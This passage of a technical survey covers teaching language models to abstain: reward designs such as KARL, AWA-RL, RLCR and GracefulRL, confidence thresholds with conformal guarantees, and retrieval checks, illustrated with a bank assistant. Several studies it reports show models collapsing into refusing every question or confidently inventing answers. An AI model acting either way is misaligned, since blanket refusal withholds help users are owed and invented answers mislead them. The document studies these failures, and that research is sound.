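| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| Adaptive reward throughout | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| Only right-or-wrong rewards in the first stage, then adaptive | 55.5 | 44.5 | 0.0 |

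In the last row, the first stage eliminated abstention entirely. The second stage couldn't restore it, because there were no abstentions left to reward.

Whether KARL improves on fixed rewards depends on the penalty for an error. If a correct answer earns a point and an error loses one, KARL scores 26.0 in this table and the fixed rewards score 23.4. For Qwen2.5 7B, the fixed rewards score higher. KARL gave 26.3 percent correct answers and 24.2 percent wrong ones, for a score of 2.1, while the fixed rewards gave 11.9 percent correct answers and 5.1 percent wrong ones, for a score of 6.8.

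AWA-RL, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose for search agents, gives each question its own abstention reward. A model trained only to answer first attempts the question, and its success rate *q* sets the reward at

1 − *q*^γ,

where *q* counts as at least 0.05 and γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes abstaining less profitable. If the success rate stays the same during training, answering pays above 0.5 when γ is 1 and above about 0.25 when γ is 0.2. A further correction lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the agent refuses less often.

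The table averages results on three sets of questions that require several searches. All the agents had practiced searching before reinforcement learning.

| Reward for abstaining | Refused (%) | Correct, all questions (%) | Correct, answered questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| 0.2 | 23.9 | 48.8 | 64.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 19.2 | 52.9 | 66.2 |

AWA-RL made the answers about as reliable as the fixed reward did, but it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points instead of 6.4. Agents that had not practiced also avoided collapse under AWA-RL, refusing 25 percent of questions at the same γ.

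Zhang and colleagues found that adding unanswerable questions to ordinary right-or-wrong training was a harder way to control abstention. When these questions made up 30 percent of the training data, unpracticed agents refused 52 percent of the test questions, while practiced agents refused only 2 percent.

Pan and colleagues take a simpler approach, keeping the 1, 0, −1 rewards but adding 1 − 2*q* to the advantage of each abstention, where *q* is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. On AbstentionBench, this beat the fixed rewards on only 17 of 31 subsets, and the result comes from a single training run.

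### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another way to avoid the trap is to make the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is

*y* − (*s* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier loss for a single answer. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.01 with a confidence of 0.1.

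If an answer has chance *q* of being right, the model earns the most by stating confidence *q*, for an average reward of *q*². It therefore also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every penalty has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0, so training could reward deliberate mistakes.

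Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions after removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Accuracy was 62.1 percent with RLCR and 63.0 percent with a right-or-wrong reward. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46, and the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was 0.68 instead of 0.50. RLCR doesn't teach the model when to abstain, so a developer still has to choose the confidence level below which the model withholds answers.

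### GracefulRL

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, keep abstention as an option but change what training maximizes. With rewards of 1, *c* and 0, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward for each question, *p*_success + *c* · *p*_abstain. Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − *c*) · log *p*_success + *c* · log(1 − *p*_error).

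The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards any response that is not an error. Only the first term counts when *c* is 0, and the weight shifts entirely to the second as *c* approaches 1.

The logarithms are meant to help a model recover when it has almost stopped answering. Suppose a model abstains on a question 98 percent of the time, is right 1 percent of the time and wrong 1 percent, and *c* is 0.4. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score for each outcome, and a softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. The gradient, which measures how strongly training pushes on a score, is 0.006 for the success score under expected reward and 0.594 under GracefulRL. If the chance of success, *p*, falls to one in ten thousand, the expected-reward gradient shrinks about a hundredfold while the GracefulRL gradient hardly changes, because a small change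 in *p* changes log *p* by 1/*p* times as much, which cancels the smallness of *p*.

Arora and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the gradient does not vanish near collapse, but the proof concerns exact probabilities. In practice, they estimate the gradient from a limited number of responses. They weight each success in inverse proportion to the number of successes in its group, so rare successes count for more. However, if every response in the group abstains, the estimated update is still zero.

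Their maze experiments show the effect of this limit. An agent could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square, which counted as abstaining. With ordinary training, the agent learned to always retreat at every tested *c* of 0.3 or more. GracefulRL worked over a much wider range, but at *c* = 0.8 the agent still learned to always retreat with 16 or 32 attempts per update, and avoiding this took 64.

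Arora and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-4B on math problems with one of five instructions attached, each paired with a value of *c*. At *c* = 0, the instruction told the model to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer. At *c* = 0.8, it told the model to be quite careful and avoid guessing. On problems from AIME, a difficult high school competition, switching from the optimistic instruction to the careful one cut the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while the success rate fell by 3.1 points. Assuming the model attempted every problem under the optimistic instruction, the share of its answers that were right rose from about a fifth to two-thirds.

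GracefulRL doesn't follow the same decision rule as expected reward. Suppose the chance *q* of being right when attempting a question is fixed, and the model can only choose what share *a* of the time to attempt it. The objective is then

(1 − *c*) · log(*aq*) + *c* · log(1 − *a*(1 − *q*)),

which is highest at

*a* = min(1, (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*)).

The table shows this share for *c* = 0.8.

| Chance of being right | Attempts under expected reward | Attempts under GracefulRL |
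|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 20% |

Under both rules, the model always attempts a question when *q* is above 0.8. Below 0.8, it never attempts the question under expected reward, but under GracefulRL it attempts it just often enough to be wrong 20 percent of the time. If the bank's model had a 1 percent chance of correctly naming the bank's architect, GracefulRL would still have it try about one time in five. These occasional attempts help in training because they let the model discover answers it has started to get right, but a customer would see them as guesses.

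The 8.9 percent error rate on AIME is well below 20 percent. This is probably because the model never solved some problems in training, so the updates for those problems pushed it only toward abstaining.

Arora and colleagues also trained models with RLCR and withheld answers whose stated confidence fell below a threshold. GracefulRL had a higher success rate than RLCR at a given error rate for both model sizes tested. This doesn't show whether it is better to train abstention or confidence, because the methods also used different algorithms. RLCR used an ordinary expected-reward algorithm, while GracefulRL used a logarithmic one. The accuracy of the larger RLCR model peaked partway through training and then declined, and the smaller one used only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers suggest that a logarithmic version of RLCR might preserve more accuracy.

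They then tested the math-trained model on AbstentionBench, where many questions can't be answered as posed. The training problems had answers, though many were too hard for the model. Its average F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 with the instruction for *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 with the instruction for *c* = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 0.590.

The instructions clearly affected behavior on these new kinds of question, but the score is less impressive than it looks. About 45 percent of the test questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have an F1 of about 0.62 on the whole set, higher than the general-purpose model's average. Some of the gain may therefore come from abstaining more often rather than from better judgment about when to abstain. The benchmark also counts it as a mistake to decline an answerable question that is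 too hard for the model, even though GracefulRL teaches the model to decline such questions. Every test prompt repeated the training instructions word for word, including the one to reply "I don't know" when not confident.

### Removing the instruction to abstain

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 on trivia and on math problems, a quarter of which were unanswerable. After training, Qwen3-4B recognized 74.2 percent of the unanswerable math problems in a test set, up from 5.5 percent. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 65.9 to 28.9 percent, and its accuracy rose from 33.7 to 45.4 percent.

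In a separate experiment, only half of the training prompts included an explicit instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When Wang and colleagues removed the instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Despite the mixed training prompts, the model had still learned to abstain only when instructed to.

One likely reason is the same lack of exploration that kept Granite from abstaining on math problems. Without the instruction, the model may almost never have replied "I don't know" during training, so the reward had almost no abstentions to strengthen. Training on the half of the prompts with the instruction would then have taught it to abstain only when the prompt allowed it and the question seemed unanswerable.

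The experiment doesn't show whether the model stopped recognizing unanswerable questions or merely stopped declining them. Probing its activations with and without the instruction could help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the customer gets an invented answer. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation.

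The result also limits what we can conclude about GracefulRL from the AbstentionBench test. Arora and colleagues changed the subject and the kind of question but kept the same instruction, so their model might behave quite differently in an assistant whose prompt never mentions abstaining.

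## How does selective prediction choose which answers to withhold?

Unlike reinforcement learning, which trains the model to abstain, selective prediction makes that decision outside the model. The model answers every question, each answer receives a confidence score *c*, and the system shows the user only answers for which *c* is at least a threshold *τ*. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the model. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow (1970), who derived the best trade-off between making errors and rejecting inputs.

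### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose the bank's assistant has answered ten questions and an employee has graded the answers. We can draw the curve of risk against coverage by sorting the answers by confidence, setting the threshold so that only the most confident answer passes, and then lowering it one answer at a time.

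| Confidence of the answer let through | Grade | Coverage | Wrong answers so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.88 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.85 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.80 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.74 | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.66 | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.60 | Right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
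| 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. It generally rises as coverage increases, but it can dip because each additional correct answer lowers the share of answers that are wrong. At full coverage, risk reaches 40 percent, the assistant's ordinary error rate.

If the bank tolerates one wrong answer in five, it can set the threshold at 0.74 and answer 60 percent of questions. A perfect ordering, with all six right answers first, would let it answer 70 percent. The area under the curve summarizes performance across all thresholds. Here it is roughly the average of the last column, 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a perfect ordering and about 0.40 for a random one.

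### Ordering and calibration

Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidences. If the assistant squared every confidence, the curve would not change, but the bank's existing threshold of 0.7 would let through four answers instead of six, raising the risk from 17 to 25 percent. To fix a threshold in advance, the bank needs either calibrated scores, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right about 70 percent of the time, or a batch of graded answers to choose the threshold from.

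Poor calibration also puts answers in the wrong order when it affects some questions more than others. If the assistant were overconfident only about insurance, its wrong answers about insurance would rank above right answers about cards.

The choice of confidence score can greatly affect how many questions a model can answer at a given error rate. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B could answer only 0.9 percent of the science questions in ARC-Challenge at a 10 percent error rate when the score was an average log-likelihood, but 46.3 percent when the score came from the model checking its own answers. The gain from self-checking was much smaller on TruthfulQA, where another likelihood score outperformed it.

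A system can also apply the threshold before the answer is complete. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate, at each step of a model's reasoning, the chance that the final answer would be right. They stopped the model when the estimate fell below the threshold. Phi-3 solved 16 percent of the competition problems in OlympiadBench. When the method withheld 90 percent of Phi-3's answers, 64 percent of the rest were right, compared with 34 percent for other ways of choosing which to withhold.

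### Thresholds compared with trained abstention

A model trained to abstain has a single point on the risk–coverage plane, because training fixes how often it answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, show why single scores can't compare such models fairly. Suppose one model answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The first gives fewer wrong answers overall and the second gives more correct ones, but the second might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about.

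Researchers compare methods at the same coverage by adjusting the threshold until the selective predictor answers as many questions as the trained model. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, models trained with TruthRL's standard rewards had an average risk of 26.9 percent. Without that training, the same models had an average risk of 31.3 percent when their confidence score was semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

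TruthRL's advantage came from getting more questions right, not from choosing better questions to decline. The original models had been wrong on 84.3 percent of the questions TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6 percent for semantic entropy. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models for accuracy alone and then withheld answers whose estimated correctness, according to a probe, fell below a threshold, the average risk fell to 26.0 percent.

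That result depends on the model. Compared with three versions of TruthRL that used different rewards for abstaining, combining accuracy training with a probe had about 5 points lower risk on Qwen3-8B but 0.3 points higher risk on average for the other two models. Its clearer advantage is control over coverage. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 required retraining, and the three versions' coverage differed by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

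### A question-answering model on unfamiliar data

All of these comparisons tested models on the kinds of questions used to train them or their probes. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, instead trained BERT on the original SQuAD and tested it on an even mix of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, which included trivia, news and multi-step questions. The model answered 81 percent of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18 to 48 percent in each of the other datasets. Refusing to answer every unfamiliar question would have withheld many correct answers.

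The model's own probabilities were a poor guide to which answers to keep. When it gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80 percent of the time on SQuAD and 45 percent on unfamiliar data. Probabilities were lower on average for the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. When the two sources were mixed, a single threshold let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions and blocked right answers to familiar ones.

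Kamath and colleagues corrected this with a calibrator, a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one foreign dataset, then tested it with a different foreign dataset. The table averages all 20 pairings.

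| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, with foreign questions added to the model's own training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and foreign questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering of the SQuAD model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

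The last row depends only on the model's accuracy. The model got about 60 percent of the mixed questions right, so even if it released every right answer, it could answer no more than 0.60/0.80, or 75 percent, of the questions at 80 percent accuracy. Training a calibrator without foreign data produced more than half of the gain over raw probabilities, and foreign data added another 2.4 points. All the methods fell far short of a perfect ordering, especially at 90 percent accuracy.

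The foreign examples helped most when they resembled the test data. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets from web pages, and examples from either one helped with questions from the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA's multi-step questions. Part of the calibrator's success may have come from recognizing the source of a question. Removing passage length from its inputs lowered coverage at 80 percent accuracy from 56.1 to 51.7 percent, and the researchers note that passage length differs greatly between datasets. When all the test questions came from a single source, the calibrator had almost no advantage over raw probabilities.

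The experiment tested whether the system could predict its own errors, since the questions were all meant to be answerable, though some TriviaQA passages lacked the evidence. To see whether the same scores could detect missing evidence, Kamath and colleagues applied them to SQuAD 2.0. With the best possible threshold, the calibrator scored only 54.0 and raw probability 53.1, while always abstaining scored 48.9. Training the model on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions didn't help the calibrator predict errors on answerable ones either, and its risk–coverage curve stayed almost unchanged.

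### A second score for answerability

Wagner's experiments with recent language models help explain why one score was not enough. He tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on questions from SelfAware and sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those with no definite answer. He gave each question two scores. The first, answer confidence, came from the probabilities of the words in the model's answer. The second, answerability, came from a probe applied to the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

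For Llama 3.1 8B, average confidence differed by 1.03 standard deviations between right and wrong answers, but by only 0.14 between wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. The answerability score differed by only 0.12 in the first comparison and by 1.67 in the second. To check that the training labels had not caused this result, Wagner retrained the probe without the wrongly answered questions. The probe still grouped them with the correctly answered ones.

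Word probabilities reflect how readily a model produces an answer, and models often answer unanswerable questions just as readily. In one exception, Wagner asked a model about invented countries, and its confidence alone identified the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, apparently because the unfamiliar names lowered its confidence.

The second score adds less than the SelfAware results suggest, because the wording of many SelfAware questions reveals their labels. CREPE is a harder test made up of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. Wagner drew equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions from it. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models.

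| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The probe's advantage was much smaller on CREPE. Neither dataset tests for gaps in a set of documents, such as the one behind the skiing question.

Even a weak second score can improve behavior. When Wagner told Llama to point out false assumptions instead of answering, it objected to 74 percent of false premises but also to 57 percent of sound questions. Giving this instruction only for the 35 percent of questions that the probe rated least answerable reduced those rates to 42 and 14 percent. The share of objections that were justified rose from 56 to 75 percent.

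### Certifying two kinds of error

Wagner's selective predictor releases an answer only if both scores clear their own thresholds. He set separate limits on two error rates: the system should answer at most 15 percent of unanswerable questions, and release at most 50 percent of the answers that would be wrong. The certificate requires three separate sets of questions:

1. Train the scores and choose both thresholds on the first set, then freeze them.
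2. On the second set, count how often the system makes each kind of error, and compute an upper bound on the true rate.
3. Issue a certificate if both bounds are within their limits, and measure performance on the third set.

Suppose the system answers none of 41 unanswerable questions. If its true error rate were 7 percent, the chance of it making no errors would be 0.93⁴¹, or about 5 percent, so Wagner can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 7 percent. One error in 28 questions gives a bound of 16 percent, and the certificate fails. Each bound has a 5 percent chance of being too low, so both hold with at least 90 percent confidence.

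The table shows the share of the model's correct answers that each method released on the third set. An asterisk marks methods that met both limits on the second set.

| Model | Confidence only | Answerability only | One score learned from both | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12%* | 50% | 88%* | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 12% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27%* | 55%* | 73% | 100% |
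| Llama 3.1 8B | 31%* | 44%* | 81%* | 75%* |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 41% | 35%* | 47% | 47%* |

On Llama, either way of using both scores released far more right answers than confidence alone. But the two-threshold method earned a certificate on only two of the five models, and the final set contained only 8 to 17 right answers per model, so the difference between 81 and 75 percent for Llama is a single question. Wagner also repeated the procedure with 100 random splits for each of four models. The two-threshold method earned a certificate in 68 splits for Llama but only 18 for Gemma. Certificates were fairly reliable when issued, as the final set exceeded the limit on wrong answers in at most 6 percent of cases and never exceeded the limit on unanswerable questions.

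The 50 percent limit also doesn't directly limit risk, the share of released answers that are wrong, because it applies to the share of wrong answers that get through. Llama answered 42 percent of answerable questions correctly. If it released three-quarters of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, 48 percent of its released answers to those questions would be wrong. No model could be certified at a limit below 50 percent, partly because the second set contained only about 20 wrong answers.

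### What a guarantee assumes about future questions

Wagner's certificate belongs to a family of statistical guarantees that includes conformal risk control. Under a typical version, the developer can be 95 percent confident that no more than 10 percent of released answers will be wrong. The developer collects graded answers, computes an upper bound on the error rate at each candidate threshold, and uses the loosest threshold whose bound is at most 10 percent. Even with no errors, the developer needs at least 29 released answers, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

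Some targets require withholding many answers however good the score is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share as

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*),

where *μ* is the model's ordinary error rate and *α* is the target risk. The formula describes a system that withholds only wrong answers. At an error rate of 40 percent and a target of 10 percent, it must withhold at least a third of its answers.

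These guarantees work with any model and any score, but they assume that calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that both sets are like random draws from the same stream. Suppose the bank certifies a threshold at which 100 of every 1,000 released answers are wrong. It then launches a ski insurance policy without adding a help page, and 200 customers receive confident, wrong answers about it. The system now gives 300 wrong answers out of 1,200, so the risk has risen from 10 to 25 percent, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

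Changing the mix of familiar questions can be enough to break the guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. Risk exceeded the 10 percent target in 47 percent of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 11 and 9 percent without the shift. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty prevented these failures for both models, but this requires knowing the relevant groups in advance.

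A threshold can fail even when the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues added an instruction to reason step by step, Qwen's risk rose to 20.3 percent under the old threshold. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that were calibrated while answering alone and then deployed where they could read other models' answers.

Larger shifts cause more frequent failures. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another and found that risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose from a list of options, such as request types, under nine kinds of shift with three training runs each. When Qwen3-0.6B used a certified threshold on the highest probability, risk exceeded the 10 percent target in 15 of the 27 tests. A learned score that also used the number of options and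 the gap between the top two reduced this to 5. In some tests, no threshold could have met the target. On banking requests and financial news, even the most confident 5 percent of the small model's choices were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time.

Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option, so that every choice was wrong, as it is when a classifier that cannot reject requests receives an out-of-scope one. Their full system withheld only about 40 percent of its choices. For the larger Qwen3-4B, that share ranged from 14 to 72 percent across the three runs.

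One response is to reweight the calibration data so that questions that have become more common count for more. Reweighting can't account for kinds of questions missing from the calibration data, and it requires the developer to know or estimate how the frequencies of the other kinds have changed. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that without further assumptions about the shift, no amount of data is enough in general to certify both a maximum risk and a minimum coverage.

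Some researchers require a minimum coverage, or share of questions answered, because a system can meet any risk target by withholding nearly everything. With a risk target of 5 percent, Saeed and colleagues' system never exceeded the limit but answered almost no questions from the shifted datasets. When Liu and colleagues tried to certify a system calibrated on SQuAD for use on news articles, their method issued no certificate.

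The more dependable remedy is to grade answers to the new kind of question and recalibrate. Salem and colleagues did this for Llama after moving from a broader set of exam questions to science questions. With 25 graded examples, they could not certify any threshold. With 50, the model answered 28 percent of questions, and with 500 it answered 70 percent.

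## How well do retrieval systems recognize that their documents lack the answer?

A confidence threshold can fail to detect that the documents lack the answer, because a model may assign high confidence to an answer that no document supports. A retrieval system can also examine the passages it retrieves.

The bank's search component turns a customer's question into an embedding, ranks passages from the help pages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's, and passes the top few to the language model. The system can abstain if every passage has a low similarity score, if a separate model judges that the passages don't contain the answer, or if the language model itself refuses to answer.

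### Why similarity isn't enough

Suppose a customer asks, "What does it cost to replace a lost debit card?" The bank's page on replacing lost cards explains how to order one and when it will arrive but doesn't mention a fee. The page and the question share most of their words, so their similarity might be 0.85. Another customer asks, "Will I pay extra to get cash in Spain?" The bank's pages answer this with "Each withdrawal abroad costs $3", but that sentence's similarity to the question might be only 0.60. No similarity threshold could block the first question and let the second through, because the first scores higher.

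A low score can still show that the bank has no page on a subject, but a high score shows only that a passage is about the right subject. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on the causes of 404 errors is highly relevant to this question but doesn't name a laboratory.

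### Judging whether the passages are sufficient

Joren and colleagues, who defined sufficient context, also built an automatic rater for it. They prompt Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the smaller questions it must resolve to answer the original question, including any arithmetic and any assumptions in the original question. The model tries to answer each from the passages, then labels the context sufficient or insufficient. For the lost card, it would look for a replacement fee and find none.

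The rater agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult question-context pairs. Because the sample is small, the rater's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87 to 96 percent. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched the labels 81 percent of the time, but that check requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can't be used on a customer's question.

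Joren and colleagues then used the human labels to compare how models from 2024 responded to the same 115 questions. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 / 14 / 2 | 10 / 40 / 50 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 13 / 5 | 23 / 15 / 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 / 3 / 11 | 10 / 37 / 54 |
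| Gemma 2 27B | 71 / 25 / 3 | 10 / 35 / 56 |

All four models abstained far more often when the context was insufficient, but they still gave wrong answers to 15 to 40 percent of those questions. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so each one changes a model's rate by about two percentage points.

Models can answer more questions wrongly with insufficient context than with none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly without any context and 66.1 percent wrongly when the context was insufficient. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient context. Those questions may have been harder, so the context might not have caused the whole increase.

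### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Models often answer correctly even when the rater labels the context insufficient, so abstaining in every such case would discard correct answers. Some of these answers come from facts the model learned in training, and some combine such a fact with one in the passages. Others are lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions.

Joren and colleagues therefore combine the rater's label with the model's own confidence. They fit a logistic regression, which weights the two signals and converts the total into a probability that the answer is wrong. The system withholds the answer if that probability is too high. In terms of the chance of being right, the rule has the form

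*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = *b* + *w*₁ · confidence + *w*₂ · sufficient,

where "sufficient" is 1 or 0. The weights come from graded answers. Suppose that for the bank they are *b* = −4, *w*₁ = 5 and *w*₂ = 2, and that the assistant releases answers with at least a 0.6 chance of being right.

| Question | Confidence | Sufficient | *P*(right) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cost to withdraw cash abroad? | 0.70 | 1 | 0.82 | Answer |
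| Which letters begin a German IBAN? | 0.95 | 0 | 0.68 | Answer |
| Does the travel insurance cover skiing? | 0.70 | 0 | 0.38 | Abstain |

The model's confidence is the same for the questions about cash and skiing, so only the rater's label distinguishes them. The system accepts the IBAN answer without a supporting page because the model's confidence in it is very high.

When both methods answered the same share of questions, the combined rule made Gemma's answers on HotpotQA over 10 percent more accurate than confidence alone did, but only at the strictest thresholds. For Gemini, the gain was over 5 percent when it answered about 70 percent of questions. The label added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions, where the label's regression weight was zero. Gemma answered only 18 percent of those questions correctly, so predicting that most answers were wrong already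 worked well.

The rater may also have limited the method's performance. For this experiment, the researchers used FLAMe, a smaller model that processes the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens (roughly 1,200 words), and they counted the context as sufficient if any single chunk was. This procedure can wrongly rate the context as insufficient when the answer depends on facts in two different chunks.

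### Searching again

Retrieved passages can lack the answer even when the knowledge base contains it, because the search can miss the right page. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the passages are sufficient and, if not, identifies what is missing. If a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies and the first search finds nothing on allergies, the check reports that gap and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events". The system keeps searching until it has enough to answer or decides to stop.

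This system correctly answered 90.1 percent of 824 questions that require several facts, even though it had to choose among four document collections. All of these questions have answers, so the result doesn't show how reliably the system stops when there is no answer to find.

Other evidence suggests that searching can make abstention less likely. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent but lowered the average abstention rate on unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The rates of the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

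As Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches, while abstention on unanswerable ones kept declining. The unanswerable questions concerned unknown facts, false premises and ambiguous requests, so the effect might differ when a company's documents merely lack a detail.

Models abstained more often when the search results contained negative evidence, such as a statement that nobody knows the answer. A bank's help pages may not include such statements, since they describe what products offer and there is little reason to list every detail they omit. The bank's assistant usually has to infer that the answer is missing because it finds no passage that provides it.

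### Testing models on known gaps

One way to create a gap in a knowledge base is to remove a known fact. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) did this in *Know Or Not*, using official information from Singapore on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. They turned the material into 331 question-and-answer pairs and filtered out pairs that resembled each other. They then asked GPT-4o each question with its own pair removed from the knowledge base, so the model should have abstained every time.

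| Instruction | Material supplied | Abstained (%) | Answers at least partly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite sources, or say that none apply | None | 1.8 | 24.0 |
| Cite sources, or say that none apply | Five most similar pairs | 40.2 | 29.8 |
| Rely only on the context | All remaining pairs | 49.2 | 25.0 |
| Rely only on the context | Five most similar pairs | 60.7 | 33.1 |

The strict instruction raised abstention by about 20 points with the same five pairs. Even in the best case, GPT-4o answered 39 percent of the questions, and two-thirds of those answers, covering about a quarter of all questions, were mostly incorrect. The test may also be easier than real use. Filtering out similar pairs helps ensure that no remaining pair contains the answer, but it also removes some of the closely related text that might lead a model to answer.

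Checking the answers afterward didn't solve the problem. When Foo and colleagues had Gemini check GPT-4o's mostly incorrect answers with a web search, Gemini accepted 59 percent of them as factual.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of defects. It starts with questions that leading models can answer correctly from the supplied text, then alters the question or the text using 176 strategies in six categories: missing information, ambiguity, contradiction, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions. Each category has three levels of severity. Questions at the lowest level are still answerable, so they reveal models that refuse too readily.

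The study tested over 30 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model could answer or give one of several refusal codes, and a refusal counted as accurate only if it gave the right reason. With a single passage, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy, at 73.0 percent. With ten passages, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 47.4 percent, and Claude's score fell to 36.1 percent.

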